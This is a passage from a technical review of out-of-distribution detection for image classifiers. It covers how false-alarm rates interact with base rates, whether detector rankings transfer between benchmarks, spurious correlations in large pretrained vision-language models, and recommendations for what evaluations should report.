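The energy score had an FPR95 of 74.22% for empty landscapes in Ming and colleagues' test at r = 0.7. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the detector therefore flags about 26 of every 100 OOD images. Suppose a system receives 10,000 images, of which 100 are OOD. The detector catches 26 of those and falsely flags 495 of the 9,900 ID images (5%). About one in twenty of the 521 flagged images is OOD.

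Accepted images are hardly safer than unchecked ones. The accepted images still include the other 74 OOD images, so their OOD share is 0.78%, compared with 1% before checking.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD and the detector flags a share $d$ of those, the share of flags that are right is

$$P(\text{OOD}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Flags that are right, FPR95 of 74.22% | Flags that are right, FPR95 of 0% |
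|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 36% | 69% |
| 50% | 84% | 95% |

The last row describes a benchmark with equal numbers of ID and OOD images. With the same detector and threshold, 84% of the flags there are right. When only 1% of inputs are OOD, five out of six flags are wrong at this threshold, even if the detector catches every OOD image. A user in that position needs a stricter threshold. Accepting 99.9% of ID images would leave only about 10 false alarms, but the detector would also catch fewer OOD images, and FPR95 doesn't measure how many fewer.

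A detector may still be useful even if only one in twenty of its flags is correct. A person who checked the 521 flagged images would find 26 OOD images, compared with about five in 521 random images. That difference matters when checking is quick and missing an OOD image has serious consequences.

An FPR95 this high isn't unusual. Li and colleagues found an average above 60% across four output-based scores and 14 networks trained on ImageNet. They conclude that better formulas won't solve the problem, because the classifier often hasn't learned the features a detector would need.

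### Do rankings carry over to other tests?

There is some evidence that a controlled test can predict results elsewhere, though it comes from a test with no attribute pairs. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023) generated OOD images that look similar to the training images but don't belong to any training class. They trained the image generator to produce pictures that look close to real ones but make several classifiers disagree. Many of the pictures contain patches of familiar objects in an odd arrangement.

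Mukhoti and colleagues report that models that do well on these images also broadly do well on conventional benchmarks, and vice versa. In their results for six ImageNet networks, each network's detectors rank in exactly the same order on the generated images and on all four conventional datasets. The table gives AUROCs for one network. OpenImage-O is a varied set of photographs, and Species contains images of plants, animals and other organisms.

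| Detector | Generated images | OpenImage-O | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.598 |
| Largest logit | 0.821 | 0.954 | 0.681 |
| Energy | 0.842 | 0.960 | 0.700 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.756 |

The generated images would help a user choose among these four detectors, because the detectors' ranking carries over to conventional benchmarks. Their absolute scores don't carry over, so the images wouldn't show whether MSP is quite good, as on OpenImage-O, or barely better than chance, as on Species. A claim of reliability depends on that. Conventional benchmarks also differ from real-world use. Mukhoti and colleagues explicitly assume that these benchmarks indicate real-world performance, which is the premise in dispute.

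In another comparison, even the order of the detectors changed. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) contains 31,807 images from 637 classes outside the usual thousand-class ImageNet. The images come from the larger ImageNet collection, so they differ from the training images in subject but much less in how people gathered them. The researchers removed ambiguous classes by hand, such as violas, which are easily confused with violins.

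They tested nine detectors on 13 networks. The table gives average AUROCs for six of the detectors. The last column measures how well each detector identifies the classifier's errors, which include every image of a new class.

| Detector | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Errors, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.869 |
| Largest logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.841 |
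| Max-Cosine | 0.858 | 0.807 | 0.848 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.825 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.810 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.659 |

ASH-B, which simplifies the feature vector before computing a score, beats MSP by 0.055 on OpenImage-O but falls slightly behind it on ImageNet-OOD. The largest gain over MSP on ImageNet-OOD is 0.009, for Max-Cosine. (The paper's text gives it as 0.007, which is the figure for the largest logit.) So the newer detectors offer little advantage over MSP when the images differ mainly in their class, and MSP catches errors best.

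The two papers are compatible. Mukhoti and colleagues mostly compared closely related output-based scores, which are likely to rise and fall together. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared more varied detectors, some of which react strongly to a change of style or image quality. So a carried-over ranking is most believable when the detectors use similar information.

The largest logit's small gain over MSP on ImageNet-OOD is also less useful than it looks. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that the two methods rank new classes about equally well. The largest logit scores higher because it rates misclassified ID images as more normal, which makes it worse for anyone who wants warnings about errors.

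Krumpl and colleagues found a sharper contrast between MSP and the Gram score. MSP separated correctly classified ID images from misclassified ones with an AUROC of 0.848, while Gram's was 0.500, which is chance. Gram was better at separating misclassified ID images from OOD images, with an AUROC of 0.897 compared with 0.677 for MSP. A user who wants to detect both misclassified and OOD images may need two scores, and *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate such pairs. It argues that a reliable classifier has to give low confidence to both its own likely errors and OOD images, and that researchers should measure these abilities together.

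### Correlations in large pretrained models

In the tests on CelebA and Waterbirds, a designer controls the classifier's training data, but nobody sets the correlation r for a large model trained on images and text from the web. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) call correlations such as the one between gender and blond hair in CelebA contrived, because they result from unrepresentative training data for a narrow task.

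The researchers looked for correlations behind the errors of an existing model instead of choosing pairs in advance. They started with 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images, of which GPT-4o got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o itself classified 1,717 of these errors as the result of a misleading association, and human annotators agreed in 194 cases. In one example, an umbrella leads a model to answer that it is raining, although the sun is shining.

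For each case, the researchers generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the case if at least one of three models was less accurate on the images with the feature by 30 percentage points or more. This left 124 correlations, each with one original and ten generated images, for 1,364 questions in all.

On the original questions, the best of the 15 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. On the generated images with the misleading feature, the best score was 51.5%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%.

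The selection of questions explains part of this gap. GPT-4o had got all the original questions wrong, so its score of 15.3% is expected, and similar models probably make similar mistakes. The filter on the generated images is also fairly loose. If a model is right half the time with or without the feature, its accuracy will be at least 30 points lower with the feature in 13% of cases by chance. With three such models that err independently, this will happen to at least one of them in about 35% of cases. The human check makes it unlikely that so many of the 124 are false, but some may be.

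After fine-tuning on generated images for some of the correlations, one model's accuracy on other correlations rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, though its general performance fell by about 14%. This suggests that models rely on misleading cues in partly similar ways across pairs, which lends some support to generalizing from a sample of pairs.

Agarwal and colleagues tested one kind of cue, the background, much more systematically. Their COVAR benchmark contains 33,000 photographs with edited backgrounds and 11 further versions of each, made by changing the scale, viewpoint, position or orientation, for 396,000 images in all. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 24 points on the edited backgrounds, but three of the 33 classes showed little or no drop and three others lost more than 50 points. A test that used only one class could therefore greatly underestimate or overestimate how much backgrounds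 affect CLIP overall.

Another method finds associations that nobody thought to test. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, have a model rank a set of images by how well they match a word, such as "person". A second model writes captions for all the images, and the method then compares how often each described feature appears among the top-ranked images and in the whole set. If the captioner mentions a feature in a share $\alpha$ of the images that have it and a share $\beta$ of those that don't, then

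$$\Delta_{\text{observed}}=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two frequencies. A captioner that makes mistakes therefore still gives the right direction on average, as long as $\alpha>\beta$. This assumes that its error rates are the same for top-ranked images as for the rest.

For one model and the word "person", Asian women's share of the top-ranked faces was 18.7 percentage points higher than their share of the whole set. On a second collection of faces, the difference was 16.8 points. Across several models, the researchers could check 15 associations on both collections, and 14 had the same direction in both. SPELUNKA could therefore help a designer decide which of the many possible attribute pairs to test for a given model.

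SpuriVerse, COVAR and SPELUNKA test what a model answers or retrieves, not whether a detector would have flagged the problem. A model could answer "rain" because of an umbrella in the image and still give that answer low confidence, which a detector could use. SPELUNKA's average AUROC of 0.93 measures how well the features it finds predict which images a model ranks highest, so it isn't comparable with the AUROCs of OOD detectors.

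It is also unclear what "out-of-distribution" would mean for a model trained on web-scale data. The training images surely include people with umbrellas in the sunshine, and a user can't count how many. The practical target is then the model's errors rather than unseen combinations of attributes. SpuriVerse would suit this kind of test because it includes matched images generated with and without the misleading feature. A tester could measure whether a detection score rises when the feature leads the model to a wrong answer.

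So a correlation that a designer creates in CelebA is weak evidence of which cues a large pretrained model relies on. It is better evidence of what happens when someone fine-tunes such a model on a small, unbalanced dataset. When Zohrabi and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on Waterbirds, detection generally got worse. Scale helps to a limited extent. Li and colleagues estimated the best result that a network's features allow by training a linear classifier on labelled examples of both ID and OOD images. With features from a very large network pretrained on web-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was still more than 0.05 below a perfect score on a difficult set of new classes.

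### What to report

A reader can judge how far a result extends if its authors state the following.

- **The target.** The authors should say whether the detector is supposed to flag unseen combinations, new classes or the classifier's errors. They should also give the classifier's error rate in each cell, so that readers with a different target can reinterpret the result.
- **Results for each cell.** With two yes/no attributes, there are two ID cells and two OOD cells, and so four AUROCs. A single overall figure can hide large differences between them, as it did for the imaginary score that simply rates men as more unusual than women. The number of images in each cell and an estimate of the labelling errors belong in the same table.
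- **Several pairs.** The authors should explain how they chose the pairs and include those on which every detector failed. For each pair, they should also train on uncorrelated data and use the same test images. An untrained network is another cheap control. It has no training distribution, so its AUROC should be near 0.5. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that some detectors on untrained networks still separated blurred photographs from ordinary ones. A similar result on an attribute test would suggest that the cells differ in image quality.
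- **Repeated training runs.** The spread between runs matters as much as the average, and if a program generates the dataset, some runs should use a new version of it. Four runs are often too few. With a standard deviation of 12 points, as in Ming and colleagues' Waterbirds results, measuring a difference in FPR95 to within 5 points would take about 45 runs at each setting. Krumpl and colleagues also recommend testing each detector on networks with different training methods.
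- **The threshold and other settings.** The authors should say which images they used to choose these, and whether any were OOD. They also need to define FPR95, because its meaning varies. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the threshold is the one that catches 95% of anomalies, and the figure is the share of normal cases that it wrongly flags. Detection rates at thresholds that accept 95%, 99% and 99.9% of ID images would let readers calculate the share of correct flags for their own base rate.
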